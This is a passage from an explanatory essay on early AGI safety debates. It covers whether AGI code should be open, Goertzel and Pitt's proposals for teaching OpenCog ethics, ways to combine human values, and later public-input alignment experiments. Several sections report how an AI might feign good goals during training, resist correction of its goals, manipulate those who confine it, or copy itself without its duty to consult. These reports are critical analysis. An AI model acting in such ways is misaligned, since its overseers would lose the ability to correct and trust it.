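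Suppose a careful AI spends a week checking each successor and has a one-in-a-thousand chance of missing a fatal change in its values. A careless copy spends a day and has a one-in-fifty chance. After a hundred successors, the careful AI would have about a 90% chance of having kept its original values, and the careless one about 13%. But the careless copy would produce its hundred successors in a hundred days, while the careful one would produce only 14 in that time. These numbers are invented, but they show how an AI that is very likely to lose its original values can still advance faster than a careful one.

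The argument is strong because it does not depend on anyone being malicious or on a takeoff within days, only on a small lead growing into a decisive one. It also gives a specific reason why publication is harmful, which is that the original developers can no longer decide how much time to spend on safety. Checking the code in public might make each copy safer, but it would not stop an impatient owner from skipping the checks.

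Secrecy does not remove the problem, because independent private projects could also race one another. Another reader replied that most companies in the field already published little or none of their code, and that few people knew what safeguards they used. If several were close to building AGI, each might hurry for fear of the others. Keeping code private would still prevent strangers from starting the race with a finished system, unless somebody stole the code, as the original scenario allows.

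Some readers worried more about delay. One wrote that too little rigour ensures disaster and too much ensures that a less rigorous project finishes first. Another proposed building an AGI without letting it improve itself, then using it to help design an AI that people could prove Friendly. He thought this would be safer than waiting for a proof if the project stayed about a year ahead of a reckless one. Publishing the code would give away that lead, so the plan supports openness about goals and methods of restraint much more than about the system itself.

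One sceptic of the Institute's position also rejected the private alternative. He doubted that a single unnoticed machine could take over the world within a month, and thought it even less likely that a small, secretive team would be the one to design effective constraints. This is a good reply to the idea that secrecy alone would produce a safe AI, but not to the narrower claim that publishing a nearly finished AI could make matters worse.

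### Four probabilities and the right to copy

LessWrong commenters argued about the same question in December 2010, in a thread about research careers. One had received private assurances that the Institute would try not to do anything nasty, and called such assurances the best anyone could hope for. Another, who supported open source, objected that developers traditionally published their code to show that they would not keep the results for themselves. He compared the Institute's assurances to those that Gollum, the treacherous guide in *The Lord of the Rings*, privately gave Frodo.

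His opponent called open-source AGI "a disastrously bad thing". He argued that anyone with the code could launch the system as well as inspect it, so many groups would decide separately whether it was safe enough, and the hastiest would launch first. He would have preferred to let trustworthy people read the code in a place where they could not copy it. He thought even this was risky, because it would reveal that the AGI existed and attract spies. The supporter replied that sharing code reduces the chance that one group will get far ahead of the rest.

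The opponent said that this would be true only if four conditions held, and he estimated the probability of each:

- There is no point at which AGIs undergo a hard takeoff (0.4).
- Everyone has to share code, and the rule is strict enough that no bad organisation can combine public code with secret improvements (0.2).
- Competing AIs remain in a stable balance of power at every stage of their development (0.05).
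- An AI cannot gain power by taking less care to keep its goals stable (0.5).

He did not multiply the figures. The chance that all four conditions held would be one in 500 if they were independent, but they are not, since competing AIs are much more likely to stay in balance if none has a hard takeoff. The figures are also his own guesses, and he did not explain how he arrived at them.

The supporter fully expected some organisations to keep their code secret, so he thought a probability of 0.8 was too low. He was therefore even more pessimistic than his opponent about the second condition, but he did not think it mattered much. He had claimed only that openness makes an extreme imbalance less likely, which can be true even if some groups cheat. The four conditions are closer to what openness would need to guarantee a balance.

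The two also disagreed about forking, or taking a copy of a project's code and developing it separately. The supporter argued that users of an open project can fork it if its owners behave badly, while users of a closed project have to accept what the owners give them. He cited LibreOffice, whose developers had recently split from OpenOffice because they distrusted its owner, Oracle. His opponent replied that abusive organisations tend not to publish their code, and that a fork gives people a better program but does not stop others from running a harmful one.

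The supporter answered that people with a good AI of their own could anticipate attacks and build defences. Another reader joked that Frodo should have given everyone in Middle-earth a copy of the Ring, since there could never be too many potential Ring-wraiths.

LibreOffice shows that forking can protect users from a bad owner, but its developers could take months to move because the program they left posed no danger to them. People who forked an AGI in self-defence would need enough computing power to run it and enough time to prepare before someone else's copy attacked them.

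## 2012: Goertzel and Pitt on openness, and on designing and teaching a friendly system

Goertzel and Pitt reported that by early 2012 the Singularity Institute preferred closed approaches to AGI. They were still building OpenCog in public. They praised the Institute's research but thought it covered only a small part of what developers would need to know to make an AGI friendly. Their paper made nine suggestions and used OpenCog as the running example. The first four were about how to design and teach an AGI, and the other five were about society, timing and groups of AGIs.

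Goertzel and Pitt wanted to make AGIs "significantly more likely than not to be Friendly", but did not believe anyone could guarantee it. Their view fell between those of two researchers they cited. Hugo de Garis thought a vastly superhuman mind would almost certainly not care about people, just as people seldom care about less intelligent animals, while Mark Waser thought greater intelligence would bring greater cooperation. If either was right, developers' choices would make little difference. Goertzel and Pitt thought good choices would improve the odds, though they admitted that nobody could estimate by how much.

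### Why they leaned toward openness

Goertzel and Pitt distrusted self-appointed elites who claim to know what is best for everyone, "even if they are genuine saints". This objection differs from Hibbard's worry about corruption, because even an honest elite can be wrong about what other people need. They had more faith in the "Global Brain", meaning people, computers and communication networks working as one system, and thought an open project could make the best use of it.

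Goertzel and Pitt also valued outside criticism, which in their experience is rarely as thorough for a closed project as for a public one. They cited Linus's law and argued that secrecy prevents outside theorists from finding specific flaws in a design. They added that building a system that conforms to the theory of Friendliness is different from discussing the theory.

Goertzel and Pitt acknowledged that terrorists might fork an open AGI project and make something terribly destructive. But they observed that much knowledge about dangerous technologies was already public and that terrorist groups made little use of it. They thought the reason was mainly social, because few people who join such groups can turn published research into working systems.

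That is a fair observation about the technologies of 2012, but it may not apply to AGI. A capable AGI could supply the engineering skill that a terrorist group lacks, and running a finished program takes much less skill than building a machine from a scientific paper. The observation also doesn't address Yudkowsky's concern. He was less afraid of terrorists than of brilliant, well-meaning researchers, who do have the skill to use published work. Goertzel and Pitt themselves said that nobody could estimate the size of the effect, or even say how safe the world already was.

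Goertzel and Pitt's last argument was that secrecy is unreliable protection. Someone might subvert a closed group's leaders, an outside power might seize its work by force, or a member might defect for money, for power or after a quarrel. They dismissed any group's confidence that it was immune. All this can happen, but a theft usually gives the work to one more group, while publication gives it to everyone at once. The argument shows that a closed project needs good security and honest staff, but not which approach puts AGI into fewer dangerous hands.

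Goertzel and Pitt called their preference an intuition and said it was impossible to balance the risks rigorously. On a later web page about open AI, Goertzel nevertheless recommended the paper as a "lengthy and in-depth discussion" of the open-source approach. Most of the paper is about how to build and guide an AGI, and only a few paragraphs directly compare open and closed development.

### Why they expected bans to fail

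Goertzel and Pitt thought it very unlikely that governments could halt AGI research until the ethics caught up. Such a halt would make the choice between open and closed projects less urgent. They considered bans before and after an "AGI Sputnik moment", which they defined as an achievement that convinces the public and policymakers that useful human-level AGI is possible fairly soon. Goertzel had hoped in 2010 that such an event would bring money to OpenCog. He and Pitt now argued that it would also make AGI too attractive to ban.

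After that moment, some countries might prohibit AGI, but others would press on for the benefits. The technology would advance faster than diplomats could negotiate, giving countries outside the ban a growing advantage. A secret AGI project would also be much harder to detect from abroad than a nuclear test. Goertzel and Pitt allowed that diplomats might have time to agree on a treaty if the great achievement turned out to be misleading and progress then stalled. They also warned that a ban that many countries broke could be worse than none, because it would move the research to "rogue nations" that might care less about ethics.

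Goertzel and Pitt argued that before a Sputnik moment, governments would have trouble defining what they were banning. A dozen AGI experts had recently held a workshop on how to test for progress toward human-level AI and could not agree on definitive tests. Programs that might be steps toward AGI were also already doing useful work throughout the economy. Goertzel and Pitt asked readers to imagine the US government forcing people back to 1997 search engines, or checking that no hedge fund programmer had replaced an approved formula with a better learning program. They predicted that if the government limited the intelligence of video game characters, hackers would illegally release smarter ones.

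These examples are persuasive about prohibition but have little bearing on milder rules. A government can require developers to test their most capable systems or report accidents without making anyone give up a search engine, and governments have since passed such laws.

In their survey of proposals, *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) accepted many of the difficulties with regulation but still generally supported it. They noted that countries had successfully regulated many other technologies, and they considered an AGI arms race one of the worst possible outcomes. They doubted that AGI would be so easy to hide, since advanced research tends to need large investments that a government might notice. They read Goertzel and Pitt as proposing open-source development instead of regulation, while Hibbard wanted both.

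A LessWrong discussion, also titled *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, began with a reader who found the criticism of regulation convincing. Another suggested government restrictions on cryptography as the closest precedent in information technology. A third replied that those restrictions had proved infeasible and governments had abandoned them. The comparison supports Goertzel and Pitt if AGI, like encryption software, is easy to copy and runs on ordinary computers. If OpenCog had succeeded, its openness would have made AGI easier to copy and helped make its founders' prediction about bans come true, because no government can recall code that thousands of people have already downloaded.

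Both camps had doubts about bans. Luke Muehlhauser, then the Singularity Institute's executive director, debated Goertzel in writing that January. In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (2012), he listed among their points of agreement that humanity is unlikely to halt technological progress voluntarily. If nobody was going to stop AGI, each side had a reason to want its own kind of project to succeed first.

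### Proposal 1: ethical knowledge in six kinds of memory

The first proposal was to design an AGI that can acquire the full range of human ethical understanding. Psychologists distinguish several kinds of memory. In a talk at Yale, Goertzel had matched five of them with kinds of ethical ability, and *AGI, Ethics, Cognitive Synergy and Ethical Synergy* (Goertzel, 2009) summarised the talk. The 2012 paper added a sixth kind, intentional memory.

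| Memory | What it holds | Ethical ability |
|---|---|---|
| Episodic | Particular events | Judging a situation by comparing it with similar ones in the past |
| Sensorimotor | Perceptions and movements | Feeling what others feel by mirroring their reactions |
| Declarative | Facts and rules | Reasoning about what is right |
| Procedural | Skills | Doing right by habit, even without being able to explain why |
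| Attentional | What to notice, and when | Paying attention to ethical questions at the right time |
| Intentional | Goals | Managing one's own aims, such as deciding when an end justifies the means |

Goertzel and Pitt thought an ethically mature mind must balance all six. A machine with only declarative knowledge might reason correctly that it should not hurt anyone, yet fail to notice that the person in front of it was in pain. One that relied on mirrored feelings might be kind to people it could see but ignore the effects of its actions on people far away.

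They then described how OpenCog could do each of these things. For example, when the system perceived another character's distress, a component that worked like mirror neurons (brain cells that respond both when an animal acts and when it sees another do the same) could focus the system's attention on what it knew about that emotion. The system could later apply what it had learned to characters it had never met. Programmers could put some ethical rules into the AtomSpace at the start, and the system could find others in its memories of past lessons.

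OpenCog's memory and learning programs already existed, but their use for ethics was still only planned. Goertzel and Pitt reported no experiment in which the system had acquired an ethical habit or feeling, so the table shows where OpenCog could store such knowledge, but not that it could learn it.

Sotala and Yampolskiy thought human-like designs seemed the most capable of learning human values, but that nobody knew how human-like a design had to be. A small difference might lead an AGI to adopt values that most people would reject. They added that people have a long record of abusing power, so even a close copy would not necessarily be safe.

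Goertzel and Pitt hoped that OpenCog's patterns of attention, which form gradually and fade slowly, would resist unethical replacements if the system had first learned to behave well. Someone who expected a hard takeoff would ask what happens when the AGI redesigns its own memory. Slow fading could help against a gradual change for the worse, but not if the AGI could find a pattern and delete it.

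### Proposal 2: teaching to suit the stage of development

Goertzel and Pitt recommended teaching an AGI ethics through lessons matched to its stage of development, following a theory that Goertzel and Stephan Vladimir Bugaj had presented at the AGI conference in 2008. The theory combined the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's account of moral reasoning, which centres on justice, with Carol Gilligan's, which centres on empathy and relationships.

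In the pre-ethical stage, a mind shows empathy only erratically. In the conventional stage, it understands fairness and the Golden Rule, and feels empathy mainly for those who resemble it. A mind with mature ethics uses reason to extend that empathy to unfamiliar people and situations, and to judge when not to follow it. In the last stage, which Goertzel and Bugaj called enlightened, it has compassion for all sentient beings and is willing to change even its deepest ethical beliefs.

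Goertzel and Pitt thought a lecture on the nature of justice would mean little to an AGI that had not yet learned to share with its peers. They planned to have human players teach OpenCog characters in a game world, using a different form of communication for each kind of memory. For example, a player might want to teach a character with four apples to share with a companion who has none.

| Memory | How the player teaches | What the character would store |
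|---|---|---|
| Episodic | Acts out a scene in which one character gives apples to another | The scene, and the player's approval when the character did the same |
| Sensorimotor | Makes a picture that conveys what it is like to be hungry | A link between a hungry companion's appearance and its own state when it lacks energy |
| Declarative | Says that those who have plenty should give some to those who have none | The rule, with an estimate of how likely it is to be true |
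| Procedural | Divides a pile of apples and lets the character copy her | A short program for dividing things into equal shares |
| Attentional | Points to the companion who has no apples | A tendency to check whether anyone has gone without |
| Intentional | Explains that she is sharing so that nobody goes hungry | Sharing, as a subgoal that serves the goal of helping others |

The next day, the character finds nine berries near two companions who have none. It has never shared berries, but attentional memory makes it look around before eating. It remembers the apples, reasons that the rule probably applies to berries too, and runs the program it learned, dividing the berries into three equal shares. If one companion then snatches all the berries, the rule and the habit may lead to different actions, and the player can teach the character something new.

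Goertzel and Pitt wanted teachers to follow their own principles, explain their rewards and reproaches, and choose lessons relevant to the AGI's life. For example, if a player tells the AGI's character to share but keeps every apple she finds, the character's memory of events will contradict the rule. They thought the contradiction could also be useful, because the character might ask about it and learn that the rule has exceptions. They intended to repeat the training in each game world and robot body until the system could recognise what the lessons had in common.

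Bugaj and Goertzel, in *Five Ethical Imperatives and their Implications for Human-AGI Interaction*, had discussed the dangers of bad teaching in more depth. They expected early AGIs to learn largely by imitation, so an AGI might pick up greed or hypocrisy from the people around it. They thought nobody should expect an AGI to follow a principle unless it had experienced or observed many examples of it. They also opposed rigid limits on an AGI's growth because they feared it would rebel, much as a malicious teenager rebels against oppressive parents. That fear assumes an AGI would resent control as a human teenager does, but a machine might not unless its designers gave it similar motives.

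If upbringing matters this much, an AGI's source code does not contain everything that makes it friendly. A stranger who copied only the program would get an untaught system and could bring it up badly. If the developers also released the trained system's memories, the stranger could still go on to teach it differently. Bugaj and Goertzel did not think anyone could reliably identify unethical developers and keep them from building AGI. They concluded that people who wanted ethical AGIs should build and teach them vigorously, which resembles Hibbard's hope that good builders would be faster.

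In 2012, Goertzel and Pitt were using OpenCog to control game characters, and they wrote that they intended to have human players act as teachers. They reported no results from such teaching.

Good behaviour in the game might also be misleading. Goertzel and Pitt planned to give OpenCog an initial bias toward seeking its teacher's approval, so a character that shared its berries might have learned to help others or only to please the teacher. The teacher could test this by watching the character when it thought she had left. But Sotala and Yampolskiy warned that an AGI with the wrong goals might pretend to have good ones throughout its education, and might hide its real goals much better than a person could. A believer in hard takeoff would add that the AGI can learn these lessons only as fast as humans play. If it began to improve itself rapidly while still at the conventional stage, it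 could become enormously powerful while it still understood fairness as a child does.

### Proposal 3: a few stable goals at the top

Goertzel and Pitt modeled their first two proposals on human ethical development, but they recommended departing from the human mind in how the system handles goals. People drop goals, pursue several that conflict, and are often mistaken about what they want. They also tend to abuse great power when nobody oversees them. Goertzel and Pitt traced human empathy partly to bodily experience, such as an infant's physical contact with its parents. A robot or game character would lack that experience, so human motives might not make it behave as people do.

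Goertzel and Pitt proposed giving an AGI one or more "top goals". The system would work out subgoals, perhaps with guidance from teachers, and would explicitly pursue these goals in a significant part of its activity. The rest could be spontaneous, since a mind does not always know in advance which activity will be useful. They expected this to alarm supporters of provably Friendly AI, and suggested that the system could check spontaneous actions for predicted harm to its goals. This check would catch only harm the AGI could foresee.

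To make the top goals stable, Goertzel and Pitt suggested representing each one as part of a network of related concepts. If the goal of helping others were just a number that had to stay above a certain level, changing that number could remove the goal. If it were connected to what the system knew about hunger, friendship and fairness, those ideas might still influence the system even after someone deleted the goal itself. They also suggested that one top goal should be to understand the others better, including how they conflict. A character that was short of energy and wanted company could then look for a way to satisfy both needs instead of going back and forth between a meal and a friend.

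The same network design would protect a mistaken goal as well as a good one. Because the surrounding concepts help define the goal, its meaning could change as the system learned, even if its name stayed the same. If the AGI reached the enlightened stage, it would be open to changing its deepest ethical beliefs, which is hard to reconcile with keeping its top goals fixed. A top goal of understanding its other top goals might help it refine them without abandoning them, but Goertzel and Pitt did not say how it would tell the difference.

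Goertzel had first considered this problem in an essay on AI morality (Goertzel, 2002), where he argued that abstract values were the most likely to survive as an AGI rewrote itself. He wanted to place values such as creating new patterns and preserving valuable old ones near the top of the AGI's hierarchy, with more specific values such as being good to humans below them. Yudkowsky wanted friendliness to humans at the top, but Goertzel thought this arrangement was unnatural for an AGI and that self-modification would almost certainly overturn it. He admitted that nobody had a scientific way to calculate the odds.

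Goertzel's Novamente system had a "PleasureNode" that worked roughly like pleasure signals in the brain. Its programmers made it respond when the system created new patterns, because they could define a pattern mathematically. They could not make it respond to human happiness in the same way, because the young system had no concept of it. Goertzel expected teachers to do this instead, by raising the system's pleasure when people around it were happy.

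This plan would have made the values that were easiest to program the most secure, and those values were not about people. An AGI that cared above all about new patterns might produce them in great numbers and find people an obstacle. Goertzel wrote that the values concerning life and happiness had "at least a prayer of survival". In 2012 he and Pitt moved closer to Yudkowsky's position by recommending that the top goals themselves follow the principle of human-Friendliness. They suggested using the Internet to find out what people valued.

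OpenCog was far from this. In 2012, its characters had demands based on a theory by the German psychologist Dietrich Dörner. They sought energy, "certainty" (which encouraged them to explore and predict their world) and "affiliation" (which made them seek company). Goertzel and Pitt said they had not chosen these demands to promote friendliness, and called their current methods "somewhat simplistic". An energy demand is also much like the simple numerical goal they advised against for an advanced system.

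Anyone who expected a hard takeoff would agree that an AGI needs stable goals, but would ask for much stronger evidence of stability, because a goal that survives ordinary learning may not survive a thousand redesigns. Goertzel and Pitt conceded that other processes in the system might sometimes make it act against its explicit goals. They also cited Stephen Omohundro's argument that advanced AIs will tend to protect their goals from change. Stability could then make matters worse, because an AGI that started with a slightly wrong goal might resist its programmers' efforts to correct it.

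### Proposal 4: slow self-improvement, with people involved

The fourth proposal concerned the moment that worried the Singularity Institute most, when an AGI begins to improve itself. Goertzel and Pitt took this possibility seriously but thought nobody could yet judge how realistic its extreme versions were. They described comparisons with nuclear chain reactions, like the one Yudkowsky had drawn in 2006, as "more poetic than scientific". Self-improvement might run into unexpected bottlenecks, or go faster than anyone predicted if the AGI discovered new principles of physics or computation.

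They recommended that an AGI do as little of this work as possible alone. Its designers should strongly motivate it to consult people and other AGIs about changes to itself. Before it replaced its reasoning program, for instance, it might explain the change, run tests its advisers suggested, and wait for their answer. Goertzel and Pitt expected the discussion to slow the process down and make the AGI less likely to develop in an undesirable direction.

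In a note, they called this almost the opposite of "AI boxing", in which developers confine an AGI and limit its contact with the outside world. According to Goertzel, Yudkowsky had similarly wanted to insulate AGIs from the outside world, including the Internet, until they understood Friendliness well enough.

Confining an AGI to a box limits what it can do, whatever its goals, while consultation gives it more people to learn from but depends on its willingness to listen. Sotala and Yampolskiy noted that a perfectly sealed box would be useless, because its owners could not observe the AGI inside, and that an AGI that could communicate might manipulate them. They valued confinement as a first line of defence against less intelligent systems but warned that it could make researchers overconfident. An AGI that consulted people worldwide would have many more chances to manipulate someone. Because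 the two methods have different weaknesses, a cautious project might combine them, keeping the AGI confined while a varied group of advisers examined each change, though this would give up much of the wide human contact that Goertzel and Pitt wanted.

Goertzel and Pitt did not describe any part of OpenCog that carried out the proposal. OpenCog was not close to redesigning itself, so there was little to slow down.

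Sotala and Yampolskiy doubted that a programmed restriction would hold a very intelligent AGI. The AGI might treat the duty to consult as an obstacle to its other goals, or keep the duty but build a copy of itself without one. They thought such limits could still help to control less sophisticated systems. Yudkowsky expected an AI to pass through that safer, less sophisticated stage quickly. In a later online exchange with Tallinn, he thought it quite probable that an AI not far above human level would become strongly superintelligent, unless its designers had made it "corrigible", or willing to accept correction. Giving an AI a motivation to consult is an attempt to make it corrigible, so Yudkowsky and Goertzel disagreed less about whether that motivation was desirable than about whether anyone could make it last.

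The reader who started the LessWrong discussion also thought the approach's success depended on how much time developers would have. He did not think it would work in a hard takeoff, or if there was a "hardware overhang", meaning enough spare computing power to run many fast AGIs as soon as someone wrote the software. But he thought it might work if a hard takeoff became possible only some time after the first AGIs appeared. People could then use that time to teach the early systems and see whether they really did ask for advice.

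Publishing the code would make that interval harder to use well, because anyone who copied the system could remove its motivation to consult.

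## 2012: Goertzel and Pitt on society, timing and many cooperating systems

Goertzel and Pitt wanted an AGI to have as many people as possible to consult before it changes itself. Their last five proposals are about the society around an AGI and how fast people build it.

### Proposal 5: connect the AGI to the Global Brain

Francis Heylighen, a cyberneticist, thought AGI would matter little compared with the Global Brain formed by people and their computer networks. Goertzel and Pitt disagreed about the long run because they expected a self-improving AGI to become far more intelligent than any system that still relied on people. But they suspected that an AGI's early development would go differently if it used the Internet freely and talked to many kinds of people.

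One benefit would be that many players in an online world could teach the AGI's characters at the same time. The AGI could give more weight to players whom others accept, judging this by how often people seek them out again. Its designers could also use the Internet to find out what people value, either by asking them directly or by recording their reactions to hypothetical cases. They could then use the answers to set the AGI's top goals. As a precedent for this kind of participation, Goertzel and Pitt cited the New Zealand Police, who in 2007 let the public help draft a new Policing Act on a wiki.

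Popularity is a weak test of ethical judgement, because a cruel person can be entertaining and pranksters can vouch for one another. A few careful teachers may do more good than a large crowd. Microsoft ran into a similar problem with crowds in March 2016, when it released Tay, a chatbot that learned partly from its conversations on Twitter. Users got it to post racist messages, and Microsoft took it offline within a day.

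### Three ways to combine people's values

If people disagree, somebody has to decide how to combine their views into one set of goals. Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) starts from the difference between what a person chooses and what he wants. In his example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Fred's "volition" is for box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was. The AI would apply the same reasoning to moral growth and work out what people would want if they were more like the people they wish to be. It would then look for wishes that these improved people shared.

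Agreement here depends on how strongly and clearly people hold a preference, as well as how many hold it. Yudkowsky wrote that a preference which 60% of humanity hold weakly and confusedly might lose to one that 10% hold strongly and clearly. The AI would also need much more agreement to steer humanity towards a particular future than to prevent something. If people's wishes were too chaotic to predict, it should call a programmer or shut down instead of guessing.

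Yudkowsky's essay includes a case in which Fred decides to murder Steve but would be horrified by the decision if he became a better person. Goertzel (2010), in *Coherent Aggregated Volition*, changed the murder to a marriage. Fred wants to marry Susie, but the AI finds that he is unconsciously drawn to her because she reminds him of his mother, and that a wiser Fred would be disgusted by the match. It concludes that the marriage is not part of his volition. Goertzel thought that discovering such things for oneself is part of being human, and that an AI would take something away from Fred by discovering them for him. He wrote that he would be extremely wary of any being that treated him this way.

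Yudkowsky had anticipated some of this. He wrote that people should not extrapolate a friend's wishes beyond the point where the friend would readily agree, because they are bad at it and too eager to interfere. But he thought a very powerful AI needed different precautions, because it would not be helping someone if it granted him a fatal wish after he ignored its warnings.

Goertzel's alternative, coherent aggregated volition (CAV), uses people's current goals and beliefs. A program would search for a single set of goals and beliefs that is logically consistent, compact, well supported by evidence, and as close as possible on average to the sets people hold. Goertzel thought researchers could already build a small prototype with simple software agents.

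Choosing which kind of average to use is a moral decision. Suppose that value set A is 1 unit away from the views of 90 people and 9 units away from the views of the other 10, while value set B is 2 units away from everybody's. The ordinary average distance is 1.8 for A and 2 for B, so A is chosen. If the programmers square each distance before averaging, which gives large disagreements more weight, A scores 9 and B scores 4, so B is chosen. The choice of formula therefore determines whether the AI may badly disappoint a tenth of the population. Goertzel listed the kind of average among several settings that he had left open, and called this openness a feature because different groups could argue for different settings. He suspected that CEV would have as many settings if anyone defined it precisely.

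By 2012 Goertzel and Pitt preferred the name "coherent blended volition" (CBV) to "coherent aggregated volition", because readers had taken "aggregated" to mean a simple average. In a blend, people combine the most important parts of their different views into something new, and everyone has to agree that the result includes enough of what mattered to them. People would create the blend together, with help from software.

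Goertzel and Pitt compared CEV and CAV using the example of an imaginary man named Bob Jones, who often feels a strong desire to kill all Martians but deeply aspires to be nonviolent. They did not apply the example to CBV, so the last entry in the table is an inference from their description.

| Method | Who combines the values | What happens to Bob's wish to kill Martians |
|---|---|---|
| CEV | A highly intelligent AI | It drops out because Bob aspires to nonviolence. |
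| CAV | A program that searches for the best fit | It drops out because few other people share it. |
| CBV | People, in long discussions | It probably drops out because others refuse to accept it, but a fear behind it might survive as a plan for defence. |

The methods give the same result for Bob, but their results would differ in a slightly different world. If most people hated Martians and were ashamed of it, CEV would discount the hatred, while CAV might keep it because it was common. If Bob were proud of his hatred, CEV would have to count it as part of his contribution and rely on other people's wishes to outweigh it. None of the methods includes the Martians' own wishes, so the Martians' safety depends on how much people care about them.

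CEV gives the best answer where people share a vice they regret, but nobody knows how to carry out CEV. Goertzel and Pitt saw no strong reason to expect that people's improved wishes would agree, or that anyone today would recognise the result as what they wanted. Goertzel had seen a related problem in experiments with Probabilistic Logic Networks, OpenCog's reasoning program. When he repaired an inconsistent set of beliefs one belief at a time, the result was sometimes very far from the original set, even though there was a consistent set close to it. He acknowledged that this was not the same as CEV.

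CAV is easier to carry out but, as Goertzel conceded, likely to inherit more of humanity's bad qualities. Ed Porter, a reader commenting on Goertzel's post, pointed out that a minority's strong wish should sometimes outweigh a majority's weaker one, which Yudkowsky's method explicitly allowed for. Another reader, Tim Tyler, asked whether a benevolent government with equal regard for all its citizens was likely to build the first superintelligence. That objection applies to all three methods, because they are guidance for well-meaning developers and selfish developers would have no reason to follow them.

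### Proposal 6: agreement between people who disagree

Goertzel and Pitt thought the Internet of 2012 was badly suited to blending. It helped people find others who shared their interests and avoid those who did not. Short posts encouraged quick reactions, and search engines showed users what they already liked. Their sixth proposal was to build technology for long, civil conversations between people with opposed views.

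They took their model from Adam Kahane, who had helped South Africans plan for the end of apartheid. In 1991 and 1992 he led meetings where 22 people from across the political divide worked out detailed scenarios for the country's future. Goertzel and Pitt thought imagining concrete events together builds trust and lets people find solutions that neither side would have reached alone.

They suggested that an AGI could help do this on a much larger scale. It might moderate a discussion or run a version of the Delphi method. In that method, experts give their views anonymously, a facilitator summarises them, and the experts respond to the summary in further rounds. An AGI could handle far more experts and choose some who disagree. It could also vote on routine matters according to a profile of each citizen's beliefs, and start a deeper discussion when an issue proved contentious.

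This is attractive but partly circular. An AGI that summarises the debate and chooses the participants can influence the values that people then give it. If its values are already slightly wrong, it may misdirect the discussion without anybody noticing. Human moderators could avoid this, but they would have trouble doing for billions of people what Kahane did for 22. Goertzel and Pitt also recognised that the technology would have to be ready before the first very powerful AGIs, which they called a significant challenge.

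### Cox's extension: negotiation as ethics

John Gray Cox (2015), in *Reframing Ethical Theory, Pedagogy, and Legislation*, proposed that an AGI learn ethics as a form of negotiation. Cox, who taught at the College of the Atlantic in Maine, thought that ethics courses train students to reason like a lone judge who applies a principle to a case. He described a class in which the Harvard philosopher Michael Sandel asked whether a doctor should kill a healthy patient and use his organs to save four dying patients. One student suggested taking organs from one of the four to save the other three. Sandel found the idea interesting but said it spoiled the philosophical point. Cox wanted AGIs to think like that student, who looked for a better option than the two on offer.

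He also wanted to replace the Golden Rule with a "Rainbow Rule", which tells us to treat others as they want to be treated. The Golden Rule works well among people with similar tastes, but it can lead a missionary to impose his own values on everyone else. An AGI will be very different from people, so it would do better to ask them what they want than to imagine what it would want in their place. Cox's last change was to call a decision objective if it takes account of as many sides as possible, even if it does not follow from a universal law.

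Bob Jones is also a problem for the Rainbow Rule, because he might want help killing Martians. Cox answered that negotiators must also consider creatures and principles that are not party to the negotiation. But then the AGI needs some other way to judge whose interests count and when to refuse a request, which are the questions the older theories tried to settle. Negotiation also works best when each side needs something from the other. Cox himself cited the ancient Athenians, who told the weaker people of Melos that the strong take what they can.

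He therefore looked for ways to give AGIs and people common interests. AGIs might work in as many human languages as possible and help to manage farms and forests. He preferred that they run on biofuel from wild forests, because solar panels might displace the plants. A moderately intelligent AGI could feel as threatened by a superintelligence as people do, and might become humanity's ally. Cox added that a truly ethical AGI might oppose people because of how they treat one another and the environment.

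Cox ended with a draft law. Anyone who applied for US federal money to develop AI would have to describe how the research might affect the chances of friendly and wise AI, and later report whether the prediction was right. Applicants would also have to consider publishing these assessments and releasing their code. Each agency would spend at least 1% of its AI research funds on ethical and social questions. Because the draft covers all federally funded AI development, nobody has to decide which programs are steps towards AGI, a difficulty Goertzel and Pitt had raised about bans. It would not have applied to companies that paid for their own research.

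### How AI companies have asked the public

AI companies have since tried parts of proposals 5 and 6 on chatbots. Anthropic trains its models with a "constitution", a list of principles that a model uses to judge its own answers. Huang, Liao and colleagues, from Anthropic and the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project, wrote one from public suggestions in *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024). They recruited 1,002 US adults who roughly matched the population in age, gender, income and region. They left out people who had never read about or discussed generative AI. Participants submitted 1,127 statements about how a chatbot should behave and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates, insults and irrelevant statements, which left 275.

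The researchers used a program to sort the voters into two groups of like-minded people, then scored each statement by multiplying the shares of the two groups that agreed with it. A statement needed a score of about 0.72, so the most popular statements did not always pass. If one group is twice the size of the other, a statement supported by 98% of the large group and 65% of the small group has 87% support overall, but it scores only 0.64 and fails. A statement with 86% support in both groups scores 0.74 and passes. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as promising but as a kind of majority rule. The scoring softens majority rule by giving each large block of opinion something close to a veto, though it does little for a minority too small to form its own group.

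About half the ideas in the public constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public's version emphasized objectivity and access for people with disabilities more. Huang and colleagues then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The model with the public's principles showed less bias on all nine social dimensions they tested, including disability, and did about as well as the other model in language and mathematics. When they asked whether the moon landing was fake, it explained the evidence, while the other model refused to answer. In March 2024 Anthropic added a principle on disability rights from this research to the constitution for its Claude 3 models.

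The experiment shows that public input can change a model, but not how faithfully the model follows that input. Huang and colleagues did not measure this directly, and *C3AI* (2025) notes that nobody had yet investigated how closely such models follow particular principles. Huang's team also left the model to decide what to do when principles conflict, which is the hardest part of blending.

OpenAI began with grants, inviting teams in May 2023 to design democratic ways of setting rules for AI, including discussion among ordinary people. According to Silicon Republic, many teams found that after deliberating, participants were more hopeful about the public's ability to guide AI. Some participants were nervous about using AI to write policy, a concern that also applies to Goertzel and Pitt's idea of an AGI moderator.

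For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each ranked four answers to each of at least five sensitive questions and explained their choices. OpenAI then had a model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, its document on how its models should behave. People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Most of the disagreements were about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of conspiracy theories.

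OpenAI changed parts of the Model Spec in response, postponed some proposals and rejected others. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) lists politically tailored content and erotica for adults among the requests OpenAI did not adopt. OpenAI's staff made these decisions in an internal review, where they also considered risks that participants had not seen, such as mass political manipulation. They did not check with the participants that the final wording matched what the participants had meant.

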